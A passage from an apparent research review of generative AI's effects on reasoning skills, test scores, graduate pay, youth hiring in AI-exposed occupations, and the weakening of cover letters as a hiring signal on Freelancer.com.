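Surveys add little to this because they record people's impressions of their own skill and effort. The 319 knowledge workers surveyed by Lee and colleagues (2025) reported putting less effort into thinking when they used generative AI, but a task can feel easier because the tool has removed the tedious part. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, 96% reported at least some learning benefit from AI, yet 64% named skill degradation as a problem. Both could be true, since a programmer may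 pick up new languages faster and get worse at solving problems unaided, but only a test could show whether this happens.

### Who keeps the skill

Some experiments found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants who had worked with AI did no worse on follow-up questions after losing it, and the less educated ones did modestly better. The researchers do not call this improvement learning, because the follow-up came immediately and did not require a new task of the same kind. But the experiment was randomised, its result was the opposite of Liu's, and the gap between education groups narrowed.

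Whether people expect to need the skill also matters. Grinschgl and colleagues, whose work Oertel and colleagues summarise, ran three experiments with 172 people each in which participants could use a tool to store information outside their heads. Relying on the tool helped them with the task but hurt them on a surprise memory test. When participants knew about the test in advance, the harm almost disappeared, even though they still had to use the tool. Go professionals who study with AI also expect to need what they learn. Similarly, a student has more reason to learn from AI when preparing for an oral exam than when only handing in an essay.

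In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was cheaper, which fits the consumer-theory prediction that people do a smaller share of their thinking alone as machines get cheaper. Those who asked did worse in the final round, perhaps because getting help hurt their later performance, although the weaker performers may have been the ones who asked.

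Personality and ability seem to matter too. Shaw and Nave found that people surrendered less if they scored high on need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking) or fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), and more if they trusted AI more. One would expect the people who surrendered less to form Hédoin's minority, who keep reasoning while most others stop.

The largest study of this question, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), follows 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website for competitive programming practice and contests that does not enforce any restriction on AI. The study looks for signs of AI use in how people practised. Stronger signs went with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among users who had qualified for the leading school or university contests, which ban AI. Among recent entrants who reached the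 university contest, those who had shifted most towards AI-style practice tended to do better there.

Talent may protect people from losing skill, but the researchers prefer the explanation that the contests select people who used AI to practise more and exclude those who had it do the work instead. Either way, two users with the same AI-assisted results online can differ greatly in what they can do alone. A supervised contest reveals that difference, but ordinary employers don't have one to consult.

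Existing expertise offers limited protection. The Polish doctors whose detection rate fell were all experienced, and so were most of the programmers who learned less about Trio. Experience probably helps people judge an answer, but it doesn't make them practise the work themselves.

### Literacy and numeracy scores

If AI were already making reasoning rare, broad tests of the population might show it. PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covered more than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies in 2025. The OECD (2026) reports its members' lowest average scores on record in reading and mathematics. A 20-point difference is roughly equivalent to a year of schooling. The 2022–25 figures in the table, from the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, compare pupils from richer and poorer families.

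| | Change 2015–2025 | Change 2022–2025 | Advantaged pupils, 2022–2025 | Disadvantaged pupils, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −28 | −14 | −20 | −4 |
| Mathematics | −22 | −9 | −14 | no significant change |
| Science | small fall | no change | −8 | stable |

Generative AI cannot explain the start of these declines. Reading peaked in about 2012, a decade before ChatGPT, and mathematics dropped sharply after 2018. The OECD's director for education suggests that less reading for pleasure and more skimming on screens may be the cause, but says nobody can be sure. PISA's closest measure of whether pupils deliberate is the share of "hasty readers", who read quickly and answer wrongly. That share almost doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%, but the period includes several years before ChatGPT, so the rise cannot be attributed to chatbots.

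About half of the decade's fall in reading scores happened in the three years after 2022, while the other half took seven years. AI may have contributed to the later drop. However, average science scores held steady over those three years, and an AI effect strong enough to set pupils back most of a year in reading should probably have hurt science as well.

In the 2025 results, pupils who drafted written work with AI every day or almost every day scored 481 in science, while those who never or almost never did scored 509, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). This may be because struggling pupils turn to AI more often. The gap also depends on what pupils use AI for. The OECD found that those who used it weekly as a general aid to learning did about as well as non-users. Frequent users did slightly better if their school had taught them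 to judge the quality of AI's answers, and advantaged pupils were more likely to have had such lessons.

That last finding supports Harrington, who expects thinking to divide by class, but the trend so far does not. Advantaged pupils' scores fell more than disadvantaged pupils' in all three subjects after 2022, which narrowed the gap. Advantaged pupils are still 85 points ahead in science, so unaided reasoning remains strongly linked to family background, but privileged families have not protected their children's skills any better than other families have.

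The OECD tested adults in 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023 for its Survey of Adult Skills. Average literacy had risen over the previous decade in only two of them, Denmark and Finland. The interviews took place too soon after ChatGPT's release for chatbots to have made much difference, so a later round would be needed to detect any effect of AI.

### How rare unaided reasoning has become

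Good reasoners can remain almost as common when average skill falls, but even a small fall can make them much rarer. Suppose scores on a reasoning test follow a bell curve and AI lowers everyone's unaided score by 0.2 standard deviations, the gap in Liu's second experiment. If 10 of every 100 people meet a demanding standard today, about 7 would meet it afterwards. With a drop of 0.74 standard deviations, the gap in Shen and Tamkin's quiz, about 2 would.

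Nobody has shown that such drops last or that they affect people evenly, and the Codeforces study suggests they are uneven. If the strongest tenth lost nothing, passable reasoners would become rarer while excellent ones stayed as common as they are now. That is close to Graham's prediction that the middle will disappear. An already small elite could then stand out more without getting any smaller.

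*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the answer is still unknown. Companies can watch millions of people use AI, but their records show what people produce, not what they learn. Experiments measure learning, but only in small groups over short periods. The preprint states that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

The evidence that analytic skill will become rarer is therefore strongest for people learning mathematics or programming with an AI that gives them the answers. Randomised studies of these learners cover tasks lasting minutes or a course of practice, and data from the mathematics platform show the same pattern over almost three years. For professionals who already have a skill, the main evidence is a three-month decline in colonoscopy performance in Poland, which the Norwegian trial did not reproduce. No study has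 yet measured a lasting loss caused by AI in adults' general ability to reason.

Never-skilling would also take time to appear. Children who were 11 when ChatGPT came out will turn 18 in 2029, and they will be the first to have had it throughout secondary school. If there are also fewer entry-level jobs, they will have fewer chances to make up any practice they missed.

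## Pay and jobs in analytic occupations since 2022

American college graduates still earn far more than other workers, but their advantage has shrunk since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Employers have also hired fewer young people into jobs whose tasks AI can do. Farnam Street forecast that independent thinkers would earn more as they became scarcer, but pay for their kind of work has so far mostly moved in the opposite direction. Economists disagree about how much of that AI caused.

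### The college wage premium since 2022

The college wage premium rose in the 1980s and 1990s, then stayed flat for two decades. José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín find that it fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*. If these are differences in logarithms, as is usual, graduates earned about 87% more than other workers in 2022 and about 78% more in 2026. Earlier studies found lower premiums for the plateau years because researchers adjust differently for age and experience, so comparisons are reliable only within one series. The 2026 premium is back at its mid-1990s level, according to The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion As The Payoff From A College Degree* (2026).

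The wage premium for graduates can fall simply because there are more of them. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín accounted for this using the standard supply-and-demand model and still found that employers' demand for graduates had dropped relative to demand for other workers. Their data, which go back to 1914, show no earlier sustained drop.

They then estimated how much of the fall in the graduate pay premium AI could explain. After 2022, wages grew more slowly in occupations with high AI exposure, meaning those where current AI can do or speed up a large share of the tasks, and graduates hold more of these jobs. By 2026, full exposure was associated with a pay loss of about 8% relative to no exposure. Given how much more exposed graduates' jobs are, this accounts for 28% of the fall in the premium. These figures imply that graduates' jobs score about 17 points higher than other people's on a 100-point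 exposure scale.

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín call these patterns noncausal, and even by their figures nearly three-quarters of the fall has some other source. The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted the abstract, wrote, "I do not see AI as driving these changes". He gave no reasons, but some trends that began before ChatGPT support his view. In *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, Katz (2025) says that the long rise in US wage inequality ended around 2015 and that inequality has narrowed modestly since. McKay found that employers' demand for degrees was weakening well before 2022. AI may have sped up a decline that had already begun.

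### What AI exposure measures

Most studies of AI and pay use ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. The researchers judged whether a language model could do or save time on each task that the O\*NET database lists for an occupation. An occupation's exposure is roughly the share of its tasks that a model could do or speed up. If four of a paralegal's ten tasks qualify, the paralegal's exposure is 0.4.

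These ratings describe what AI could do, whether or not any employer uses it. They score a task the same whether AI takes it over or helps a person do it faster, and they ignore how hard the task is. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, found that occupations with nearly identical exposure differ greatly in how far AI opens them to people with less expertise. Some researchers instead use records of how people actually use AI. The Anthropic Economic Index, for example, sorts conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude by task and by whether users hand the work over or do it together with Claude.

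To estimate AI's effect, researchers usually compare how pay or employment changed after ChatGPT's release in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Suppose analysts' pay rises by 10% over three years and cooks' pay by 15%. AI explains the five-point gap only if the two would otherwise have risen equally. But a staff shortage at restaurants may have raised cooks' pay, or high interest rates may have hurt the banks that employ analysts. The gap can also understate what analysts lost, because if some of them lose their jobs and become cooks, cooks' pay rises less too. Even a perfect comparison shows only how one group did relative to the other.

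Workers in exposed occupations also differ from other workers in many ways, including education. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) reports that 71% of workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations had a college degree before ChatGPT's release, against 9% in the least exposed quarter. Anything else that affected graduates after 2022, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom, will look like an effect of AI unless researchers control for it.

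### Pay in exposed occupations

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, tried to remove such influences by comparing occupations within the same industry and year. They used a government survey of pay by occupation from 2018 to 2025, limited to industries with a lot of office work, such as finance, information and professional services. They also adjusted for how easily people could do each job from home.

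Before 2022, pay followed much the same path in occupations more and less exposed to AI. By 2025, median pay in occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure had fallen by 4.9% relative to pay in those at the 10th percentile, while the number of jobs showed no detectable change. The relative fall in pay had been larger in 2024, at 6.7%.

Pay for new jobs fell further. Azar and colleagues also used Revelio, a database that draws on online CVs and job adverts. On the same comparison, advertised pay had fallen by 8.7% by 2026 and starting pay by 10.8%. Employers can lower an offer more easily than an existing salary, so pay for new jobs should change first. The advertised pay figure is more reliable because Revelio estimates starting pay from several sources, including adverts, salary websites and visa applications.

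Starting pay fell by about 7.5% in junior posts and 3.2% in mid-level ones, with no significant change in senior ones. Junior staff over 40 also had losses, so youth alone does not explain the pattern.

The yearly rate at which workers in exposed occupations moved straight to another employer fell by 2.8 percentage points, or about 29%, while the rate at which they left for a long spell without work did not change. People often get a raise by moving or threatening to move, which is harder when few other employers are hiring. Azar and colleagues also found that exposed workers' decisions to leave now depend less on pay, and infer that employers have gained power to hold pay down. If so, an analyst could earn less without having become less useful.

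According to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Graduate Premium* (2026), Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero found that the extra pay associated with each additional year of schooling fell by about half a percentage point, or 7% of its earlier value, in the occupations most exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release. Over a four-year degree, that is roughly two percentage points. The extra pay for each year of experience rose for early years and fell for later ones, with the turning point at about 18 years.

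But average pay in those occupations did not fall behind. Levy Yeyati and colleagues report raw figures, not adjusted for inflation, in which it rose by about 28% from the period before ChatGPT to the period after, compared with 24% in the least exposed quarter. Schooling seems to matter less for pay within exposed occupations than it used to, even though pay in these occupations as a whole kept up with pay in manual ones. Azar and colleagues probably got a different result on average pay because they compared more and less exposed workers within the same office-heavy industries.

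### Fewer openings for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks employment using payroll records from ADP, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI and divides them into fifths. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

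Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The number of young workers in exposed jobs fell because employers hired fewer of them. Those already in these jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them.

The losses were largest in occupations where people mostly use Claude to take over tasks. Where people mostly use it to help them work, employment was flat or rising, and workers over 40 did slightly better than in other occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the written-down knowledge taught at universities more readily than the judgement people pick up on the job. This would explain why the losses fell on new graduates rather than on colleagues with fifteen years' experience. It also suggests that employers still value some deliberate thinking when it comes with experience.

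Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap, and some of their checks shrink it. When they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference in young workers' employment between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI falls from 18% to 9%. Something other than AI, such as schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt the job market for graduates. But if AI reduces employment by replacing skills graduates learned, controlling for education also removes part of AI's effect.

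The pandemic also distorts the trend. Young people's employment in exposed occupations rose sharply in 2020 relative to unexposed ones, then fell back to its 2018–19 level by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. It has since dropped about 17 percentage points below that level. The end of the pandemic boom can therefore explain the decline before ChatGPT's release, but not the decline since.

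The direction of the gap is more certain than its size. Between 2022 and 2024, payroll records showed a 13% gap between the most and least exposed fifths, while a large national survey showed a gap of only about 2%, which could be due to chance. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations compared with the whole country.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI had initial employment rates five percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower. Their earnings were lower partly because they took jobs in lower-paying sectors. Graduates' average pay can fall this way even if no employer cuts salaries, for example when law firms hire fewer assistants. In *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Smith (2026) concludes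 that AI has reduced demand for work it does more efficiently than people.

### Falling pay without job losses, and job losses without falling pay

Azar and colleagues find lower pay and no job losses, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues find fewer jobs for young workers and little difference in base pay. These findings conflict much less than they first appear to.

In an occupation with 1,000 analysts, 80 of them aged 22 to 25, a 19% drop in the young group would cut about 15 jobs, or 1.5% of the total. A study of total employment could easily miss a change that small, even though it would matter a great deal to new graduates.

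Slow hiring could also explain both results. When firms recruit less, fewer young people get in and people already employed get fewer outside offers. This is consistent with Azar and colleagues' finding that workers moved between employers less often, and with Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding that hiring and departures fell across all ages after 2022. Employers would then save money by not replacing juniors who leave and by giving smaller raises to staff who have fewer other offers.

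The payroll records cover only base salary, leaving out bonuses, overtime and shares, which make up more of the pay in highly exposed, well-paid occupations. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs.

But the two studies still conflict on pay for new hires. Azar and colleagues find that pay for new positions fell more than pay in general. In the payroll records, young recruits' starting pay has no clear link to exposure to AI. Large firms may have kept their starting salaries and offered fewer posts while smaller firms offered lower pay, or Revelio's estimates may be wrong. For now, there is stronger evidence that employers are hiring fewer juniors than that they are paying each junior less.

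### Denmark and Beijing

If AI is reducing young people's employment, we might expect the reduction to be largest at firms that use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could check this by linking surveys to Danish government records of pay and hours. They surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations highly exposed to AI, such as law, accounting and software development, and followed their pay until December 2024.

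Workers who used chatbots earned about the same as similar workers who did not. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%, and the result was the same for people who used chatbots every day or reported saving a lot of time. Employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

The Danish study is the best evidence for sceptics such as Cowen, but it has two gaps. First, a firm that has not adopted AI may still stop hiring trainees because it expects to adopt it soon, or because it is losing business to competitors that already have. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss both effects. Second, the data stop at the end of 2024. AI agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply in the past year, so the chatbots in the study could do much less of an analyst's job than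 current systems can.

Work did change in Denmark, where most AI users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some took on new ones, such as checking AI's output. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people, but they were too few to affect the average. Many moved into IT support and office work, which do not require formal credentials. If AI helps people enter jobs for which they previously lacked the expertise, it will also increase competition for those jobs.

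He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, found a pattern closer to the American pay results. They scored each neighbourhood's exposure to AI from the jobs advertised there in 2018, and tracked nearly 5 million adverts up to 2024. In 2023, advertised pay fell by about 17.5% relative to other neighbourhoods for each standard deviation of extra exposure. By 2024 the estimated fall was about 10% and was no longer statistically significant. Educated workers kept moving into the exposed neighbourhoods while pay there fell. He and colleagues think that AI let less educated people do work that used to need a degree, and that too many graduates were competing for the remaining jobs.

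AI alone probably does not explain a fall of that size in one year. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and pay in the exposed districts had been dropping since 2021, when the government was tightening its control of technology companies. He and colleagues allow for that campaign, the pandemic and the property slump, but when they checked their result with a second method, the trends before ChatGPT were not parallel. The study supports the direction of the American findings but adds little evidence about their size.

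### Projections of the return to analytic skill

Because the data so far cover only the first few years, several economists have modeled what comes next. Their conclusions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how AI affects a job.

Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, assume that AI automates some information-processing work and that workers spend the freed time on the rest of their job. Suppose two consultants spend 20% of their time analysing data and 80% dealing with clients. One scores 100 at analysis and 50 with clients, and the other scores 20 and 70. If pay follows the time-weighted average of these scores, both rate 60 and earn the same. If AI then takes over the analysis, both spend all their time with clients, so the first consultant's rating falls to 50 and the second's rises to 70.

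Freund and Mann estimated the distribution of such skills from the careers of Americans in a long-running survey, using 38 kinds of task instead of two. In their projection, the return to analytic skill falls and the return to social skill keeps rising, as it did in the period Deming studied. Skilled manual work also gains. Since high earners tend to have more analytic skill, low earners gain more overall. Moderate exposure to AI helps workers on average, because AI takes over tasks they were not especially good at, but high exposure hurts them, because it takes over the tasks they were best at.

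Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, add the possibility that AI makes a task easier without taking it over. A person with modest writing skills can then do work that only good writers could do before. In their middle scenario, average wages rise by 28%, while the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 24%. Returns fall for every skill they measure, most of all for verbal skill, while mathematical and manual skill keep much of their value. Engineering degrees gain value, while degrees in law, political science and philosophy lose value. That would hurt Graham's good writers, who owe their advantage to verbal skill. People also learn less on the job in this model, because they build skill by doing demanding tasks and AI makes the tasks less demanding.

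Hosseini and Lichtinger combine that loss of scarcity with a gain in productivity. If AI lets nurse practitioners do part of a diagnosis, more people can compete for work that only doctors used to do, which holds doctors' pay down. But AI also saves doctors time, and if patients want more care, doctors' pay rises. Hosseini and Lichtinger had language models rate how much expertise each of more than 19,000 tasks needs, with and without AI. Upper-middle occupations gain productivity but lose scarcity. At the very top, pay rises sharply because so few people are close to qualifying that lower requirements let in hardly anyone. In their main calculation, the productivity effect is larger and inequality between occupations grows. In a separate version that includes only the effect of lower barriers, inequality falls by about 9% in the long run, and most of that fall takes nine years.

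Hidalgo-Pérez's *The AI-Driven Skill Premium* (2026) comes closest to the prediction that scarce thinkers will earn more. In his model, AI helps only workers who know enough to catch its mistakes, which become harder to catch as it improves. Workers above about 0.54 on a scale of expertise gain from using AI, and those below lose. A senior worker at 0.70 becomes somewhat more productive, while a junior at 0.15 becomes much less productive because checking takes more time than AI saves. Over ten years in the model, real wages rise by 13.5% for experts with the time and money to keep learning and fall by 28.7% for insecure workers, raising the ratio between the two groups' pay from 1.33 to 2.12.

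SmarterArticles describes an experiment in which patent lawyers trained with an AI assistant and then worked without it. Senior lawyers kept their gains, but juniors on average did not. SmarterArticles also reports a finding by the consulting firm PwC that jobs in which AI raises the required expertise were growing twice as fast as jobs in which AI lowers it.

Hidalgo-Pérez's model is weakest in assuming that only experts can check the machine's work. Programs can already check mathematical proofs that no person has read through. Most analytic work has no such checker; for example, a program cannot certify that a merger is wise. Still, if machines can eventually catch each other's errors, the premium he predicts would shrink or disappear.

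| Model | Assumption behind the result | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Freund and Mann | AI mostly automates information processing, and each worker's skills stay fixed | AI that also deals with clients and colleagues, or workers who retrain |
| Althoff and Reichardt | AI makes tasks easier for less skilled people | Less skilled people who are slow to adopt AI, or AI that does the whole task |
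| Hosseini and Lichtinger | AI saves most time in expert jobs, and few people are close to qualifying for the top ones | Clients who want little more expert work than they already buy |
| Hidalgo-Pérez | Checking AI takes expertise, and more of it as AI improves | Machines that check machines |

Althoff and Reichardt tested one of these changes. When less skilled workers face higher costs of adopting AI, the pay ratio falls by 15% instead of 24%, and average wages barely rise.

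Each of these shows what follows if its assumptions hold, and is not a forecast in the ordinary sense. Hidalgo-Pérez expects a rising premium for people who understand their field and use AI, not for people who work without it. The same is true of the doctors in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, and of the graduates Hassan and colleagues describe, who gain by learning new tools first.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence and Foundational Skills of Israeli Workers* (Debowy, Epstein and Weiss, 2026) uses the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tests people directly instead of counting their years of schooling. Among Israelis aged 25 to 65, those who scored one standard deviation higher in literacy, numeracy or problem solving earned 26% to 31% more. Workers in occupations highly exposed to AI scored higher, averaging 270 in literacy compared with 243 for other workers. But a given difference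 in skill was associated with about the same difference in pay in both groups.

Debowy and colleagues conclude that general reasoning would keep its value even if AI eliminated the jobs exposed to it, because people could use their skills in other jobs. If AI replaced most exposed workers without raising productivity, average wages would fall by 5% to 9%. They expect the savings from AI to outweigh this loss, and so predict that literacy and numeracy will become more valuable. They present this as an answer to writers such as Harrington who expect a post-literate society.

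Their data are from 2022 and 2023, before most employers had adopted AI, so they show what skills were worth at the start of its adoption. All ten of their estimates put the return higher in exposed occupations, but none was statistically significant. Above all, the argument assumes that other jobs will keep rewarding literacy and numeracy. Those skills may also become worth less for a shop manager whose phone can read a contract or compare suppliers' prices. Althoff and Reichardt include that kind of change in their model, which is why their returns fall.

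### Whether status can rise while pay falls

Deliberate thinking could gain status even as pay for analytic work falls. People admire marathon running and chess, though few people make a good living from either. Pay has also fallen only slightly so far. Graduates still earn over 75% more than other workers, so analytic jobs have not yet lost the prestige that comes with a good salary.

But Hybrid Horizons suggests that much of that prestige may depend on the salary. If pay kept falling, anyone who wanted credit for reasoning well would have to reason where others could watch, and a market analyst has few chances to do that.

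The decline in hiring may do more than the decline in pay to make good reasoners rare. Most analysts learned by doing simpler versions of their seniors' work, and employers now offer fewer people that chance. Those who still learn the skill may be the ones who can afford to practise without such a job. Hidalgo-Pérez's model assumes that workers with savings and secure jobs can spend up to half their time learning, while insecure workers can spend 8%. If the real difference is similar, the ability to reason unaided could become a sign of wealth, as Harrington predicts, even while employers pay less for it.

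## Cover letters on Freelancer.com and the loss of writing as a signal

People who reason for a living mostly have to prove that ability to future employers in writing. AI has made writing weaker evidence of it, and the change is clearest on Freelancer.com, where businesses hire people for short online jobs. Employers there used to favour applicants whose cover letters responded closely to the job, but they cared much less about this once software could write such letters in seconds. Two research teams have traced the change using the company's records of every letter, price and hiring decision.

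### How hiring works on the site

An employer posts a job, such as adding a scrolling section to a website, with a budget. Freelancers apply with a price and a short proposal, which serves as a cover letter. The site ranks the applications by a score based mostly on each freelancer's past work and reviews there. Neither the price nor the letter affects the ranking. The employer reads down the list, may open a private chat with some applicants (a callback), and hires one of them or nobody. Afterwards each side rates the other, and the ratings count towards the freelancer's future rankings.

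In April 2023 Freelancer.com launched the AI Bid Writer. With one click, it turns the job description and the freelancer's profile into a finished letter, which the freelancer can edit or send unchanged. Freelancers need a subscription of at least $8.95 a month to use it, and employers cannot see who has used it.

### Measuring whether a letter fits the job

Both teams needed to distinguish letters written for one job from letters that would suit any job. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, had an AI model grade about 1.6 million letters on nine questions. Five concern tailoring, including whether the applicant has read the details of the post and understands how complex the task is. The other four concern general quality, such as relevant experience and clear English. Tailoring counts double, and a letter almost identical to another by the same freelancer gets no points for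 tailoring. The maximum score is 18. On a small sample, the model's grades matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) used a simpler measure. A letter scores higher the more words it shares with the job description, and unusual words count for more. For the website job, repeating "horizontal scrolling" would raise the score more than repeating "website". The measure does not distinguish applicants who understood the job from those who only echoed its vocabulary, but it took little enough computation to apply to 5.8 million applications. In the months before the tool's launch, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring was associated with a 17% higher chance of getting the job.

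### What a good letter used to be worth

Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Before ChatGPT, a cover letter one standard deviation better raised an applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting the asking price by $26, when the average asking price was about $150. Employers valued letters tailored to the job, but placed no detectable value on good English, a professional tone or a mention of relevant skills.

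The letters were useful because they showed effort. The site recorded how long each freelancer took to apply after opening a job post. The same freelancer wrote a better letter when she spent longer on it, and freelancers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Accounting for time spent reduced the link between letter quality and a five-star rating by about 41%. Putting effort into an application seems to have been easier for people who would also do the job well, which is what Spence's model requires of a signal. But only people who got the job were rated, so the ratings cannot show how the rejected applicants would have done.

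Applicants spent only a minute and a half on average, and half of them took less than 45 seconds. That is far from deliberate thinking in the usual sense, and employers were mostly rewarding people who had read the brief. Such a small effort could distinguish between applicants only while there was no quicker way to produce the same letter.

### After ChatGPT and the writing tool

Letters from the site's tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters from before ChatGPT. Back then, applicants with the highest-scoring letters were hired nearly four times as often as the average applicant. For jobs posted after March 2024, the hiring rate was about the same at every score. When Galdin and Silbert controlled for price, reputation and country, a better letter still helped a little, but only as much as cutting the price by $15, down from $26 before ChatGPT.

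Scores for how well letters were tailored varied more after ChatGPT than before, so employers could still have picked out the tailored ones. They had less reason to, because the scores no longer predicted who would finish the job with a five-star rating. Among letters written with the tool, those that took longer even scored lower. The time a freelancer spent still predicted a five-star rating almost as strongly as before, but employers could no longer judge that time from the letter.

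Cui and colleagues found that, from the months before the tool's launch to the months after, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52% and the link with job offers disappeared. The change came within the first month, although only about one letter in six came from the tool. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted tailored letters more than those who had not.

Freelancers who did not use the tool also gained less from tailoring their letters. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for other letters. Some of those other letters were probably written with ChatGPT, which the site's records do not show. But freelancers who wrote without AI would have had the same problem, because employers could not tell their letters from AI-written ones.

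The tool helped weak letter-writers most, which narrowed the gap between applicants. Most users sent its letters with little or no change, and more than three-quarters of the letters were sent within a minute of the freelancer clicking on the tool. Freelancers who had written more tailored letters before the launch spent longer editing. About three more minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29-percentage-point higher chance of winning the job, which is large compared with the average chance of 0.44%. Cui and colleagues caution that freelancers may spend longer on the jobs that suit them best, which would produce the same pattern.

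Not every writing aid has this effect. *When the Scaffold Stays On* describes a field experiment by Wiles and colleagues with software that corrected jobseekers' writing but did not compose it. Jobseekers who had the software got more work and higher pay, and their employers were no less satisfied. Correcting errors makes what people say about themselves easier to read, as it does for Fourie's researcher who writes in a second language. Software that composes the whole letter also makes applicants look as if they have thought about the job, even if they haven't.

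### A simulated market without letters

AI may have changed much else on the site, including how fast coders work and which jobs employers post. To isolate the effect of losing the letters, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. They used each applicant's price and time spent to estimate two hidden qualities, the applicant's ability and the lowest pay they would accept. Then they simulated the same market without letters.

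That could hurt able freelancers. Suppose one coder would do work worth $160 to the employer and asks for $120, while another would do work worth $130 and asks for $100. An employer who can tell them apart hires the better coder and gains $40 instead of $30. Without letters, the employer expects work worth $145, the average, from both and hires the cheaper one. Galdin and Silbert estimate that abler freelancers do tend to need higher pay, although the correlation is only 0.19.

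In the simulation, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers who needed high pay had the largest fall, at 24%. Nobody has observed such a shift in the real market.

In the simulation, winning prices fell by 5% and freelancers as a group were 4% worse off. Employers were very slightly better off, because lower prices more than made up for weaker work. As in the essay example, able applicants have the most reason to want a new test of ability.

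### How the simulation compares with what happened

Cui and colleagues found no change after the tool's launch in the share of jobs that employers filled, the share that freelancers completed, or the prices freelancers asked and received. This conflicts with the simulation less than it seems to, because the simulated share of jobs filled fell only from 40.9% to 40.2%, which would be hard to notice in real data. The simulation also removed letters entirely, whereas real letters were still about half as strongly linked to callbacks as before. Cui and colleagues followed the market for only five months after the launch and describe their result as preliminary.

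Galdin and Silbert's records cover one more year. The table's rows on letters and reputation show the price cut that would help an applicant as much as a one-standard-deviation improvement in either one. Their "after" figures come from jobs posted after March 2024.

| Coding jobs on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Value of a better letter | $26 | $15 |
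| Value of a better reputation score | $28 | $46 |
| Jobs won by the lowest bidder | 24% | 16% |
| Average winning price | $113 | $108 |

The winning price fell by about 5%, as in the simulation, but twice as many people were applying for each job, which would lower prices anyway. The lowest bidder also won less often, which one would not expect if employers had started choosing mainly by price, but having more rivals could explain that too. Lowering a bid by a dollar helped an applicant about as much as it had before.

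Employers on the site turned to reputation, and Cui and colleagues found that the link between the site's reputation score and callbacks grew by 22%, although the link with job offers barely changed. Reputation looks like a poor substitute for the letter, because in Galdin and Silbert's model, everything else an employer can observe, such as reputation and country, explains only about 3% of the differences in ability between freelancers.

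Reputation is still useful to an employer despite the 3% figure. The model estimates ability from the effort people put into their applications, so it captures the kind of ability that letters could reveal. Freelancers with better reputations were more likely to finish with five stars, both before and after ChatGPT, so reputation seems to contain different information from the letter. An employer who relies on it may avoid bad hires but will miss the newcomer who has understood the job unusually well.

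Neither study measures the ability of the people employers hired after AI arrived. The completion rate for coding jobs fell by only about 1%, but a completed job can still be mediocre. The evidence that letters lost their value is strong, but the claim that able freelancers lost work as a result depends on the model.

### Recruiters who know who used AI

Employers on Freelancer.com had to guess which applicants had used AI. An employer who knew might still value a letter written without it. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues tested this in *Labor Market Signals*, using letters for entry-level jobs at four large companies, including Philips and PwC.

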